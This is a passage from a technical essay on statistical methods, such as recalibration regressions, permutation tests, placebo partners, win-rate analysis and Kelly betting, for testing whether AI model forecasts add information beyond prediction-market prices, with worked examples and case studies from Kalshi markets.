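| Finance | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.37 |

If a is 0, a slope of 1.83 means that political events priced at 70% happen about 83% of the time.

It is safer to estimate a and b from earlier questions of the kind the model will forecast than to treat these slopes as fixed corrections. Many trades concern the same event, and allowing for this makes the standard errors about 50 times larger. The political slopes are also estimated with more weight on large trades, and they fall by an average of 0.33 if every trade counts equally.

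The intercept a captures a different bias, the crowd's tendency to overestimate or underestimate a whole class of events. *The knowability of the future*, since published in *PNAS*, found this kind of bias among 1,014,122 forecasts. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026) reports that the platforms overestimated the chances of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated those involving elections. Even so, overall calibration was already good after the first quarter of a contract's term. Accuracy improved later mainly because forecasters got better at telling which events would happen, the kind of improvement a model with new information would bring.

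### Letting the regression recalibrate the crowd

Recalibration can make an ordinary weighted average more accurate than the crowd even when the model adds no new information. Suppose a crowd gives 30% to events that happen 20% of the time and 70% to events that happen 80% of the time. A model turns every 30% into 10% and every 70% into 90%. The crowd and the model both have a Brier score of 0.17. Averaging their forecasts equally gives 20% and 80%, which match the event frequencies, and lowers the score to 0.16. The best ensemble weight for the model is therefore ½, even though the model uses only the crowd's forecast.

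To avoid this, researchers can add the model's forecast to the recalibration regression:

log-odds of the event = a + b × (log-odds of C) + g × (log-odds of M)

As before, C is the crowd forecast and M is the model's. The regression fits a and b freely, so it can shift the crowd's forecasts up or down and spread them out. The coefficient g therefore measures what the model adds beyond a recalibrated crowd. In the example, the model's log-odds are always 2.6 times the crowd's, so adding M to the regression does not improve the fit.

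Economists have used similar tests since the 1980s. Yock Chong and David Hendry proposed in 1986 that one forecast *encompasses* another if the second explains none of the first's errors. In 1990, Ray Fair and Robert Shiller compared economic models by regressing actual growth on two models' predictions, with an intercept and weights that did not have to add up to one. Michael Clements and David Harvey extended encompassing tests to probability forecasts in 2010. In these terms, an AI model adds information if the recalibrated crowd forecast does not encompass its forecast.

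Leaving the weights free to sum to more than one also matters when the crowd and the model have independent evidence. Suppose both start at 50%, and each then finds independent evidence that justifies 70% on its own. Together, the evidence justifies 84%, because the log-odds add up. The correct values of b and g are then both 1, while an average whose weights sum to one cannot exceed 70%.

The regression corrects the crowd in the same way in every domain, so g can be positive even when a model adds no information about individual questions. A model that raises every election forecast and lowers every conflict forecast would get a positive g just by correcting the biases that the *PNAS* study found. A researcher can prevent this by fitting a separate a and b for each domain, and for short and long horizons if there are enough questions. The categories have to stay broad, because very narrow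 ones would contain too few questions to distinguish the crowd's bias from chance.

### A matched example

The same test is easier to see with questions that all have the same price. Suppose 200 questions are priced near 30%. The model gives a higher probability than the market on 100 of them and a lower one on the other 100:

| Model's forecast | Questions | Events that happened |
|---|---|---|
| Higher than the price | 100 | 38 |
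| Lower than the price | 100 | 22 |
| All | 200 | 60 |

Overall, 30% of the events happened, so the market was perfectly calibrated at this price and recalibration could not have improved it. But the events that the model thought more likely did happen more often. If the model's direction were irrelevant, the difference between the two frequencies would have a standard error of

√(0.3 × 0.7 × (1/100 + 1/100)) = 0.065

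The observed difference is 0.16, so z = 0.16/0.065, or about 2.5. If the true difference were zero, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 1.4% of the time.

If the model answered 40% on the first group and 20% on the second, the log-odds regression would estimate g at 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 1.43. The model probably adds information, but 200 questions are too few to estimate precisely how much.

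The result would be much weaker evidence of new information if most questions in the first group were about elections and most in the second were about conflicts. If election questions priced at 30% resolve yes 38% of the time and conflict questions priced at 30% resolve yes 22% of the time, a model could produce the whole table by recognising the topic. The researcher should therefore compare questions with the same price within each topic.

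### The permutation test

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a version of this comparison that doesn't need a formula for how the crowd's forecasts relate to outcomes. The study tested whether people add information to an algorithm, using emergency doctors' decisions to admit or discharge patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. The decisions reflected information that was missing from the inputs to a standard risk score, even though the score was arguably more accurate than the doctors.

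The same test works with the roles reversed, so that the crowd's price takes the place of the algorithm and the model takes the place of the doctors. It has four steps:

1. Pair up questions that have the same crowd forecast, or nearly the same.
2. Calculate the model's total squared error on all the pairs.
3. For each pair, toss a coin and swap the model's two forecasts if it lands heads. Calculate the total squared error again, and repeat the whole step many times.
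4. Find the share of these shuffled versions in which the model did at least as well as it really did. This share is, in effect, the p-value.

If the model adds no information, it makes no difference which of the two questions each forecast belongs to. If it does add information, swapping usually makes its score worse. For questions 1 and 2, a swap changes the total squared error by

2 × (M₁ − M₂) × (Y₁ − Y₂)

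A swap therefore changes the error only if one event happened and the other did not. It increases the error if the model gave the higher probability to the event that happened.

In the example of 200 questions, a researcher could pair each question from the first group with one from the second. Suppose both events happened in 8 pairs and neither did in 48. In 30 of the remaining 44 pairs, only the event with the higher forecast happened, and in 14 only the other one did. If the model again answers 40% and 20%, the test comes down to the chance of getting at least 30 heads in 44 coin tosses. That chance is about 1.1%, so the test agrees with the z-score.

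Only differences between the model's forecasts affect the result, so a model that is 10 points too high on every question gets the same p-value as one without that bias. Hedging by halving all of those differences doesn't make the test easier or harder to pass.

The pairs have to be close. If a researcher pairs a question priced at 28% with one priced at 33%, a model that copies the price will give the higher forecast to the second, and that event really is more likely. Swapping would then tend to worsen the copier's score, and the copier would seem to add information. Alur and colleagues give a limit on the false-positive rate, in which ε is the largest amount by which the true odds of a swap differ from 50:50 in any pair. At a significance level of α, with L pairs and K shuffled versions, the rate is at most

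α + (1 − (1 − ε)^L) + 1/(K + 1)

With 100 pairs, even an ε of 0.001 could add almost 10 percentage points to the false-positive rate. When the prices match exactly, ε is zero. Exact matches are fairly easy to find on a market that quotes prices in whole cents, though harder to find if the pairs must also match by domain.

Other researchers have adapted the test. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) uses it to examine whether college advisers rely on information outside students' administrative records when choosing whom to help.

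### AIA's extremising step

These tests are directly relevant to AIA's ensemble gain on liquid markets. Before AIA's system reports a forecast, it multiplies the log-odds by √3 (about 1.73), which turns 60% into 67% and 70% into 81%. Forecasters call this push away from 50% *extremising*. *AIA Forecaster* justifies the step by pointing out that language models give forecasts too close to 50%. On the 498 ForecastBench questions, extremising improved the Brier score from 0.114 to 0.108. The researchers took √3 from earlier theoretical work, so they did not tune it to the test questions.

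Extremising can also make sense for a pooled human forecast when people have different evidence. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) analyses how the right way to combine forecasts depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. If three people each have separate evidence that would move them from 50% to 70%, all the evidence together justifies about 93%. Their average is 70%, which would be right if they all had the same evidence.

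The extremising step could explain part of AIA's ensemble gain. Suppose a political contract is priced at 70% but its real chance is 82.5%, as a slope of 1.83 implies. A system with no information beyond the price also arrives at 70% before extremising. Averaging that forecast with the price would change nothing, but extremising raises it to 81%, and an ensemble that gives it a third of the weight forecasts about 74%. This improves the expected Brier score by 0.008, compared with AIA's gain of 0.005 across all its liquid markets.

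Many of those markets may have had this bias, because the researchers kept only questions about politics and policy, economics and finance, and AI and technology. But multiplying the log-odds by √3 never moves a forecast by more than 12 points, and AIA's system typically differed from the price by about 21 points, so it was doing much more than extremising the price. Some of the remaining disagreement may have been information and some may have been noise.

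The researchers recognised a similar problem when they compared the system with superforecasters. They also extremised the superforecasters' forecasts and called such a correction "arguably required to produce a fair comparison". But their ensemble was a weighted average of the system's forecast and the uncorrected market price, so it could recalibrate the price only by giving weight to the system's forecast.

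The log-odds regression would avoid this problem. Multiplying the model's log-odds by √3 divides g by √3, so the extremising step changes neither the regression's fit nor the p-value. A simpler check is to rerun AIA's own regression with an extremised copy of the price in place of the system's forecast. If the copy produced a gain of about 0.005, the published result would be poor evidence of new information.

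Tiwari and colleagues compared their pool with a recalibrated version of the existing forecast, so correcting this kind of bias is less likely to explain the 3.35% improvement they found.

### Random error in the crowd forecast

Noise is a harder problem, because neither the regression nor the permutation test removes it. Suppose the available evidence supports some probability for each event, and both the crowd and the model miss it by independent random errors of about 10 percentage points. The model has no evidence beyond what the crowd already has. The crowd's errors add 0.1² = 0.01 to its Brier score. Averaging the two forecasts halves this amount, a gain of 0.005, which is the same as AIA's. The coefficient g would also be positive, because the model's forecast helps to show which way the crowd erred.

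Averaging several runs improved AIA's score. On the 498 ForecastBench questions, one run of the system without its final corrections scored 0.1182, and the mean of ten runs scored 0.1140. All ten runs used the same model, but each did its own search, so part of the improvement may have come from finding different articles.

Ville Satopää, Marat Salikhov, Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers proposed a way to separate these effects in 2021, called the *bias-information-noise model*. It assumes that a hidden number Z decides each event, which happens if Z is above zero. The forecaster perceives an imperfect signal S and turns it into a probability. The model then defines three quantities:

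- Bias is the average of S − Z, the forecaster's tendency to see events as more or less likely than they are.
- Information is the covariance of S and Z, or how closely the signal follows what decides the outcome.
- Noise is the rest of the signal's variance, var(S) − cov(S, Z), which has nothing to do with the outcome.

A researcher could use the statistical model to compare the crowd forecast with the ensemble. If the ensemble improves mostly because it has less noise, the language model may be contributing no more than any second opinion would. If the information term rises, the language model has probably contributed evidence or reasoning of its own. *Collected Notes on Aldrich-McKelvey Scaling* (2023) summarises the main finding about plain averages, that they reduce noise but don't necessarily reduce bias or increase information.

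*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) applies the method to a language model trained with several scoring rules as the reward. Training with the Brier score improved the forecasts mainly by increasing information. With a logarithmic score, a comparatively large share of the improvement came from reducing noise. The comparison was with the untrained model, so it doesn't show whether either version's forecasts added information beyond a crowd forecast.

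The method may be too imprecise to analyze small ensemble gains. It assumes that the hidden signals are normally distributed. In the same study, the fitted model's implied improvement differed from the actual improvement by about 1 to 2% of the untrained model's Brier score, while AIA's ensemble improved on the market price by only about 4%.

### Placebo partners

A more direct test replaces the language model with a *placebo partner*, a second human forecast that should reflect roughly the same information as the crowd forecast. This could be the price of the same event on another market or the median forecast of a separate group of people. If adding the placebo improves the crowd forecast as much as adding the model does, noise reduction is enough to explain the model's gain.

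The researcher can then add the model to an average that already includes the placebo. Suppose the market price, a second market's price and the model all have independent errors of 10 points, and none has evidence that the others lack:

| Forecasts in the average | Brier score due to random error | Gain from adding the last one |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | 0.0100 | – |
| Market price and model | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
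| Market price and second market | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| Market price, second market and model | 0.0033 | 0.0017 |

The model still improves the average after the second market is added, so a positive gain at that stage isn't proof of new information. But the gain is only a third as large as it was without the second market, and a model with new information would keep more of it.

The two human forecasts should be as independent as possible. Traders who notice that a contract is cheaper on one market buy it there and sell it on the other, which pushes the prices together. Averaging two nearly identical prices can't cancel much error, so the placebo's gain would be too small and the model would look better than it should. The two markets must also have the same resolution rules, or their prices may differ because the questions differ.

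Randomly splitting a survey into two halves avoids both problems, provided the respondents answered privately. Each half is noisier than the full survey, so the researcher should add the model to one half and compare that gain with the gain from adding the other half.

For surveys, the number of respondents also limits how much noise there is to remove. If individual answers vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of 49 people has a random error of 20/√49, or about 3 points. Removing all of it would improve the Brier score by only 0.0008. The average of eight people has an error of about 7 points, and removing that would improve the score by 0.005. Noise reduction alone could therefore explain a gain of 0.005 over a panel of eight, but not over a large survey.

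No such formula exists for market prices, but for noise reduction to explain AIA's gain of 0.005, the price would need random errors of at least 7 percentage points, or about 10 if the system's own errors were as large. Traders could easily profit from errors that large in a busy market, but the errors could last for days in a quiet one, and some of AIA's markets may have been quiet.

Noise would also explain why Tiwari and colleagues found that model forecasts should get more weight when combined with those of the least active crowds. Another possible explanation is that busy crowds had already used the information in the models' forecasts. Replacing the model forecast with a second human forecast, as a placebo, could help to decide between the two. If the human forecast also helped much more in quiet markets than in busy ones, and by about as much as the models did, noise would be the simpler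 explanation.

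## Analysing the questions on which model and crowd disagree

A model can improve on the crowd forecast only on questions where the two differ. Regressions and placebo partners measure that improvement as an average, which doesn't reveal which disagreements the model won or where its information came from. To find out, a researcher can examine the large disagreements directly:

1. Fix a threshold before seeing any outcomes, for example a disagreement of 20 percentage points in either direction.
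2. Sort the disagreements by the crowd's price and the time left until resolution, and by topic if there are enough of them.
3. In each group, compare how often the model's side won with how often the price implied that it would.
4. Read the cases, both those the model won and those it lost.

Researchers need to choose the threshold for disagreement and the groups of questions before seeing the results, because trying several and reporting the best one will usually produce a result that favours the model. For example, the lead that Halawi and colleagues' system had over the crowd on uncertain questions almost vanished on new data.

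### Price-implied win rates

On a single question, the model beats the price if its forecast is closer to the outcome. Outcomes are always 0 or 1, so this depends only on whether the forecast is on the correct side of the price, not on how far away it is. If a price of 10% is right, a model that forecasts higher wins one time in ten, and a model that forecasts lower wins nine times in ten.

A 50% win rate is therefore the wrong benchmark. A model with no information about the events could win 90% of the time by lowering every 10% price to 9% and raising every 90% price to 91%. A model that uses good information to find underpriced long shots might win only 20% of the time.

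The right comparison is the *price-implied win rate*:

(1/n) Σ cᵢ

Here cᵢ is the price of the side the model moved towards, which is C if it moved up and 1 − C if it moved down. If the questions are independent and the prices are right, the number of wins has a standard deviation of √(Σ cᵢ(1 − cᵢ)).

A model's win rate in a prediction market is little evidence of its skill unless we also know the prices it paid. *Prediction Arena* (2026), in which language models traded on Kalshi with real money, reports that the models generally won less than 50% of the time on political markets, and links this to the difficulty of political forecasting. But a model that paid an average of 20 cents for its contracts would be doing well if it won 30% of them.

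Repeated disagreements about one event also need care, because a single outcome settles them all. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) describes a hypothetical trader who buys a contract every day on whichever side a forecaster favours relative to Kalshi's price. A trader who followed Polymarket's prices would have made 73 cents per dollar on the national presidential contest, but that figure depends on one election result.

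### Informative disagreements that are too large

Suppose 100 events each have a price of 10%, the model gives each of them 40%, and 20 happen. The outcomes favour the price in 80 cases and the model in 20. But the price implied that only 10 events would happen, and if it were right, 20 or more would happen only about 0.2% of the time.

| Forecast for all 100 events | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Price, 10% | 0.17 |
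| Model, 40% | 0.20 |
| A third of the way from price to model, 20% | 0.16 |

The model scores worse than the crowd, but combining its forecasts with the crowd's could have produced a better score than either. The model's forecasts differed from the crowd's in an informative way, but by too much.

The break-even point lies halfway between the two forecasts, so the model would have beaten the price outright only if more than 25 of the events had happened.

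### Adjusting for topic and time to resolution

The price-implied win rate takes the price at face value, which can be a mistake. On Kalshi, *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* finds that the average calibration slope across topics and trade sizes rises from 0.99 in a contract's last hour to 1.32 more than a month before it closes. If the slope is the only bias, a price of 10% can mean quite different things:

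| Contract priced at 10% | Slope | Share of events that happen |
|---|---|---|
| Weather, last hour | 0.69 | 18% |
| All topics, over a month left | 1.32 | 5% |
| Politics, over a month left | 1.73 | 2% |

For weather contracts in their last hour, the model in the example could have achieved nearly all of its 20% win rate by correcting the market's calibration. For political contracts with more than a month to run, 20% would be about nine times the expected rate. A researcher should therefore use other questions to recalibrate the prices, then calculate the implied win rate from the corrected prices.

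### Claude's disagreements in TimeSeek

*TimeSeek* reports win rates for large disagreements at several price levels. Its 150 Kalshi markets were split evenly across politics, sports, macroeconomics, science and technology, and finance. Each had at least $5,000 of trading and resolved after October 2025, the latest training cutoff among the ten models tested. The models forecast each market on five dates, from just after it opened to just before it closed. They made every forecast both with and without web search, and were never given the market price.

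The table breaks down the 303 forecasts on which Claude Opus 4.5, with search, differed from the price by more than 20 points. A win means that Claude was closer to the outcome than the price was:

| Market price | All forecasts | Large disagreements | Claude's win rate | Price-implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–60% (toss-up) | 129 | 68 | 80.9% | 40–60% |
| 30–40% or 60–70% | 100 | 52 | 65.4% | 30–70% |
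| 10–30% or 70–90% | 267 | 102 | not reported | 10–80% |
| Under 10% or over 90% (near-certain) | 254 | 81 | 19.8% | under 10% |

The last column gives only ranges because the study doesn't report the exact prices or the direction of each disagreement. The ranges are still enough to draw a conclusion for two of the rows.

On toss-up markets, Claude won 55 of 68 disagreements. Even if it had sided with a 60% favourite every time, the prices would have implied only about 41 wins. Recalibration is an unlikely explanation, because correcting the calibration slope barely moves a price near 50%.

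On near-certain markets, Claude won 19.8% of the 81 forecasts that differed by more than 20 points from a price under 10% or over 90%. Its Brier score on these forecasts was 72% higher, and so worse, than the market's. But a difference that large had to be towards the unlikely side, so the prices implied that Claude would win less than 10% of the time. The worked example has the same pattern of a worse score than the market's but more wins than the prices implied. Suppose the unlikely side had an average price of 5% and Claude gave it the same probability every time. Given the reported scores, Claude's probability would have been about 59%, and the best forecast would have been about 20%, roughly a quarter of the way from the price to Claude's answer.

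The 65.4% in the second row is harder to judge, because it would be very good if Claude had mostly backed outsiders and unremarkable if it had mostly backed favourites. But Claude's Brier score on those questions was 17% lower than the market's, so its forecasts were more accurate overall where the two disagreed.

Across the three reported rows combined, Claude won 105 of 201 disagreements, or 52%, whereas the prices implied it would win at most 42%. Comparing the 52% with 50% instead can misleadingly suggest that Claude did no better than chance.

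These results call for caution for several reasons. The same market can appear at up to five points in its life, so the 16 wins on near-certain markets could come from as few as four markets, and the 55 on toss-ups from as few as 11. The researchers report no confidence intervals. Also, 73% of the markets resolved "no". If the toss-ups resolved "no" at the same rate, a model that always forecast below the crowd on them would have won 73% of the time, not far short of Claude's 80.9%.

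Leakage is another possibility. The search tool returned only results dated before the forecast, but Paleka and colleagues found that search engines date pages unreliably. Claude did best on sports, where its Brier score was 29% lower than the market's with search and 36% higher without it. The lead with search is surprisingly large, given that the market uses real money and dedicated bettors follow these events closely. Claude may have found injury reports and team news, but a few leaked results would have the same effect on its score.

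How Claude compared with the market also depended on when it made the forecast. Its Brier score was 17% lower than the market's just after the market opened and 83% higher just before it closed. Four of the ten models beat the price at the start and none did at the end. The percentages exaggerate the late gap, because the market's score is probably very small by then. If the market scores 0.02 and the model 0.04, the model's score is 100% worse, although the difference is only 0.02. Early prices are also a weaker benchmark, because few people have traded yet.

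A model can make different errors from the market without disagreeing usefully. Of the ten models, Intellect-3 made errors that were least correlated with the market's (0.19, against 0.21 for Claude), but it did worse than the market price even on toss-ups, where seven models did better than the price.

### Disagreements that a threshold in points misses

A threshold of 20 percentage points excludes some strong disagreements. A model that correctly lowers a market's probability from 8% to 1% cuts the odds by nearly a factor of nine but moves only 7 points. On near-certain markets, the only forecasts that can pass the threshold are therefore those that give the unlikely outcome a higher probability than the crowd does.

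Those moves can matter. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* cites Crane and Vinson's finding that, in the 2020 American election, a trader who followed the website FiveThirtyEight's forecasts would have profited against prices on the PredictIt market only on near-certain contracts. This is easily compatible with *TimeSeek*'s seemingly opposite result, because FiveThirtyEight may have beaten those prices by moving closer to 0% or 100%. A researcher can capture both kinds of disagreement by setting the threshold in log-odds, though some of the moves towards certainty will be recalibration.

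### Why the largest disagreements over-represent model errors

It is tempting to look for a model's best insights among its largest disagreements, but most of those are mistakes. Suppose the available evidence supports some probability for each event, and the model and the crowd both miss it by independent, normally distributed errors. The disagreement is the model's error minus the crowd's. If the model's errors have a standard deviation of 15 points and the crowd's 5, the model's share of an average disagreement is

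15² / (15² + 5²) = 0.9

When the two forecasts are 40 points apart, the model is on average 36 points off and the crowd 4.

Occasional blunders by the model make it responsible for an even larger share of the biggest gaps. Suppose a model misreads 20 questions out of 1,000, and its forecast on each is more than 50 points from the price. It is also that far from the price on five other questions, where it has good evidence. Misreadings then make up 2% of its forecasts but 80% of its largest disagreements. Prices in busy markets are less prone to such blunders.

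The record of real models fits this account. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, measured how far twelve models' forecasts were from market prices. The score in the last column is a version of the Brier score in which higher is better:

| Model | Within 5 points of the price | At least 50 points away | Score relative to the market |
|---|---|---|---|
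| Gemini 3 | 81% | 2% | +0.002 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 2% | 0.000 |
| GPT-5.2 (high reasoning) | 61% | 4% | −0.038 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 50% | 8% | −0.069 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 37% | 19% | −0.140 |

The models that disagreed most with the crowd were also the least accurate. The most accurate models may have stayed close to the crowd partly by copying it, since the forecasts came from the project described in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, where prompts could include market data.

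Gu and colleagues also found that the model was wrong in most disagreements of more than 50 points. That alone proves little, because the win rate implied by the price has to fall as the gap widens. For example, a model's forecast can be 70 points above the price only if the price is 30% or less, so if the price is right, the model will be wrong at least 70% of the time.

A fairer test needs the contract prices. For the two most cautious models, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.6, these can be roughly estimated from the reported returns from betting with the model on each disagreement. If 10.5% of contracts won and each dollar spent returned $2.98, the contracts cost about 3.5 cents on average.

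| Size of disagreement | Win rate | Approximate price-implied win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50–70 points | 17.6% | 14% |
| 70–90 points | 10.5% | 3.5% |
| Over 90 points | 2.9% | 1.6% |

In all three groups, the outcomes the models favoured happened somewhat more often than the prices implied, so even these extreme forecasts may have contained a little information. But the best adjustment would have moved the price less than a tenth of the way towards the model's forecast. The samples are also small, because these disagreements make up only about 2% of the two models' forecasts.

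### What causes a disagreement

A win rate can't show why the model and the crowd differed. To find out, researchers have to read the model's reasoning and check it against the public record. Disagreements that favour the model tend to have one of five causes, and they don't all count as added information:

| Cause | What to check | Does the model add information? |
|---|---|---|
| Fresher news | When the news appeared and when the last trade took place | Only to the older price |
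| Dispersed public facts | Whether the facts were available and correct | Yes |
| Inconsistent prices | Prices of related contracts | To the single price, but perhaps not to the full set |
| Misread resolution rules | The exact wording, dates and data source | Yes, if traders misread them |
| Stale quotes | The gap between buying and selling prices | No, because the quote was not a current crowd forecast |

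*Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) points out that two otherwise similar analysts may disagree simply because one has newer information. Such disagreements can be large. The paper adds that forecasts can converge once everybody's information is out of date, so agreement between a model and a crowd isn't a sign that either is well informed.

One of Gu and colleagues' cases concerns the quarterback Kirk Cousins, whom the Atlanta Falcons released on 11 March 2026. A Kalshi contract would pay out if Cousins stayed in Atlanta or retired. The price for "yes" was 78 cents, while Claude Opus 4.6 put the chance at 3%, citing same-day reports that Cousins wanted to keep playing and that Arizona was his most likely destination. The contract resolved "no". Gu and colleagues credit the model with combining news that the market price did not yet fully reflect.

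The quotes suggest a less flattering explanation, which is that the market price was a poor measure of the crowd's opinion. "No" cost 83 cents, so the highest offer for "yes" was 17 cents, while somebody was willing to sell it at 78. The crowd's opinion could have been anywhere in between. Claude's forecast was 75 points below the selling price but only 14 below the buying price. Researchers can avoid such cases by recording both quotes and dropping any market where they are far apart.

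In a second case, the market's prices for two rainfall thresholds were inconsistent. On 25 January 2026, "yes" cost 98 cents on a contract for more than two inches of rain in Dallas that month, and "no" cost 5 cents. Gemini 3 gave "yes" a 22% probability. Official data showed 0.48 inches up to 23 January, and forecasters expected a winter storm to add between 0.5 and 0.8. Gemini also detected that the market gave more than three inches a higher probability than more than two, which is impossible. The month's total stayed below two inches. Comparing the prices for the two thresholds was enough to show that at least one was wrong, but the weather data were needed to tell which way to correct them.

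In both cases, the model and the market differed by 70 to 90 points. The two models lost between eight and nine disagreements of that size for every one they won. Gu and colleagues describe none of the losses, so the cases show how a model can be right when a confident market is wrong, but not how often each cause occurs.

### Disagreements about resolution rules

Two more cases come from a live test in which Gemini 3 had access to market data and traded on Kalshi for 26 days. One contract asked whether the American president would sign any executive orders between 19 and 25 April 2026. Gemini's forecast initially matched the market price of about 77%. On 22 April it fell to 31%, while "yes" still cost 66 cents. The new forecast took into account that a widely reported order dated from 18 April, one day too early to count. The president signed no executive orders that week.

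Anyone could have checked the date without waiting for the outcome, so this is better evidence than the win alone. But Gemini's claim that traders had confused the two weeks is only a guess. Traders may have known the date and expected another order by Saturday. The price later moved towards Gemini's forecast, but it would have fallen anyway as days passed without an order.

The other contract was about whether the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve would hold more than 415 million barrels on 1 April. It had held 415.44 million for weeks, but on 11 March the Department of Energy announced a release of 172 million barrels, and the price of "yes" fell to about 12 cents. On 28 March Gemini's forecast was close to the market's, at about 13%. Two days later Gemini reversed its forecast after combining two facts. The department had awarded the first contracts for the release only on Friday 27 March,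 and the official weekly report gives the reserve's level as of 7 a.m. on Friday, before any of that oil could have left. The next report again showed 415.44 million barrels.

This is the clearest example of added information among the four cases. Both facts were public, and neither was enough without the other. But Gemini's input included the price, and the model had missed the same point two days earlier, so the case doesn't show that it would reliably find such points.

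Finding facts like these may require patience more than exceptional insight. *Can AI Reason About Politics?*, an account of an experiment with an automated trading agent, attributes any edge to applying ordinary human insight to thousands of contracts, far more than a person could follow closely. If so, models should add the most information in markets that few people have time to research.

Some questions have resolution rules too vague to establish whether the model or the crowd is right. Gu and colleagues excluded a contract on the top AI model of the month because its rules didn't specify which ranking to use. A disagreement on such a contract is partly about how the exchange will resolve it.

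### Reading disagreements before the outcomes are known

Knowing the outcome makes it easy to find good reasons for the winning side, so it is better to read the cases before the questions resolve. The forecasting company FutureSearch did this, and on 26 February 2026 it published the 30 largest disagreements among 153 Kalshi questions, along with the models' reasoning. It had already excluded markets where insiders probably knew the answer, as well as sports and cryptocurrency markets, where it expected specialised traders to have an advantage. Each forecast was the median of three model runs. One research step collected expert opinions and prediction market forecasts, so the models' forecasts were not independent of the crowd.

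The 30 contracts on the list represent fewer than 30 independent disagreements, because five mention Greenland and three concern the Texas Senate race. Two of the Greenland contracts have almost identical titles, about whether the United States would take control of any part of the island "before January 2027" and "before 2027". Their prices were 41% and 15%, and the models gave them probabilities of 10% and 7%. Unless the rules differ or one title is wrong, the two prices can't both be right.

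The largest gap was on whether SpaceX would launch more than 12 rockets in February. With two days of the month left, the market price was 6% and the models' forecast was 45%. Traders could count the launches so far, so the models' forecast seems more likely to reflect a wrong launch count than information traders had missed.

Another gap depended on Kalshi's rules. The models gave xAI a 78% chance of having a top-ranked AI model during 2026, while the market price was 50%. One model's reasoning was that xAI had probably already reached first place in January, and that there was about a 60% chance this would count under the rules. Reading the rules closely would do more to resolve this disagreement than further research on xAI.

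FutureSearch did not report outcomes with the list. A researcher could extend the exercise by recording the suspected cause of each gap before the questions resolve, then comparing win rates by cause. If the model's side won more often than prices implied in disagreements based on dispersed facts, but not in suspected misreadings, the classification could help decide how far to adjust the price next time.

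## Betting against the market as a test

A betting test places a bet at the market price when a model's forecast disagrees with it. A contract that costs 30 cents and pays $1 if an event happens breaks even on average when the event has a 30% chance. Trading on forecasts that only repeat the price therefore gains nothing on average and loses money after fees. Steady profit suggests that a model's forecasts contain information the price doesn't reflect. But traders can also make money without forecasting anything, and a model whose forecasts do add information can still lose money through trading costs or badly chosen stakes.

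### The Kelly rule and the log score

John Kelly proposed a rule in 1956 for choosing stakes so that wealth grows as fast as possible in the long run. Suppose a "yes" contract costs q, a "no" contract costs 1 − q, and the bettor believes the event has probability p. The bettor spends a share p of all their wealth on "yes" and the remaining 1 − p on "no". Each dollar spent on "yes" buys 1/q contracts that pay one dollar each, so the bet multiplies the bettor's wealth by

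p/q if the event happens, or (1 − p)/(1 − q) if it doesn't.

(A "yes" and a "no" together cost a dollar and pay a dollar, so they cancel out. When p is above q, the bettor gets the same result by staking (p − q)/(1 − q) of their wealth on "yes" and keeping the rest in cash.)

The logarithm of the bettor's wealth changes by log p − log q if the event happens and by log(1 − p) − log(1 − q) if it doesn't. The *log score*, an alternative to the Brier score, is the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what happened. The change in log wealth therefore equals the bettor's log score minus the price's. A bettor who copies the price has p = q, so their wealth stays the same.

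With p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, the bettor stakes 20% of their wealth, which then grows by 20% or shrinks by 20%. If such events really happen 60% of the time, the average log growth is

0.6 × ln(1.2) + 0.4 × ln(0.8) = 0.020

or about 2% per bet. At that rate, 100 bets in a row would multiply the bettor's wealth by about 7.5. The growth depends heavily on whether the belief is right:

| Real chance, with a price of 50% | Growth per bet if the bettor believes 60% | Growth per bet if the bettor believes 55% |
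|---|---|---|
| 60% | +2.0% | +1.5% |
| 55% | 0.0% | +0.5% |
| 50% | −2.0% | −0.5% |

In the middle row, the bettor who estimates a 60% probability is right that the contract is underpriced, but stakes too much for their wealth to grow. The more cautious bettor also thinks it is underpriced, but stakes less and makes money. An overconfident model can therefore fail this test despite having useful information, just as it can when it is scored directly against the price.

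### Staking in proportion to the disagreement

Gu and colleagues analyse a simpler rule, which is to buy M − C contracts, where M is the model's forecast and C is the price. If M − C is negative, the bettor buys that many "no" contracts instead. The profit on a question is (M − C)(Y − C), where Y is the outcome, and some algebra gives

2 × profit = (C − Y)² − (M − Y)² + (M − C)²

Averaged over many questions, the first two terms are the crowd's Brier score minus the model's, and the last is D, the mean squared disagreement from the averaging formula. Dividing the average profit by D gives the best ensemble weight, so before costs, these bets make money exactly when giving the model some weight would have improved the crowd forecast. For example, Model B from the first section would have bought 0.4 contracts at 50 cents on each question and won 70% of the time, for an average profit of 0.4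 × 0.2 = 0.08. Dividing that by its D of 0.16 gives its best weight, ½.

This also means that profit, like an ensemble's gain, can't separate new information from recalibration.

Gu and colleagues prove a general version for any scoring rule that rewards honest forecasts:

expected profit = score gap + divergence − liquidity loss

The score gap is how much better the model's forecast scores than the market price. The divergence measures how far apart the two forecasts are and is never negative. The liquidity loss is the extra amount the bettor pays because their own buying pushes the price up.

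The market's liquidity affects what a profit shows about the model. In a very deep market, the bettor buys every share at C and profits whenever the real chance is on the model's side of C. Some older markets use an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade and raises its price as people buy. A bettor who keeps buying until the price reaches M pays more for each successive share. The resulting liquidity loss exactly cancels the divergence, leaving only the score gap, so the bettor profits only if the model is more accurate than the price.

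### How a more accurate model can lose money

Equal bets can turn an accuracy advantage into a loss. Suppose a model forecasts 100 events that all have a price of 50%:

| | 90 events | 10 events |
|---|---|---|
| Model's forecast | 52% | 80% |
| Real chance | 45% | 80% |
| Expected profit from one "yes" contract on each | −$4.50 | +$3.00 |
| Expected profit from M − C contracts on each | −$0.09 | +$0.90 |

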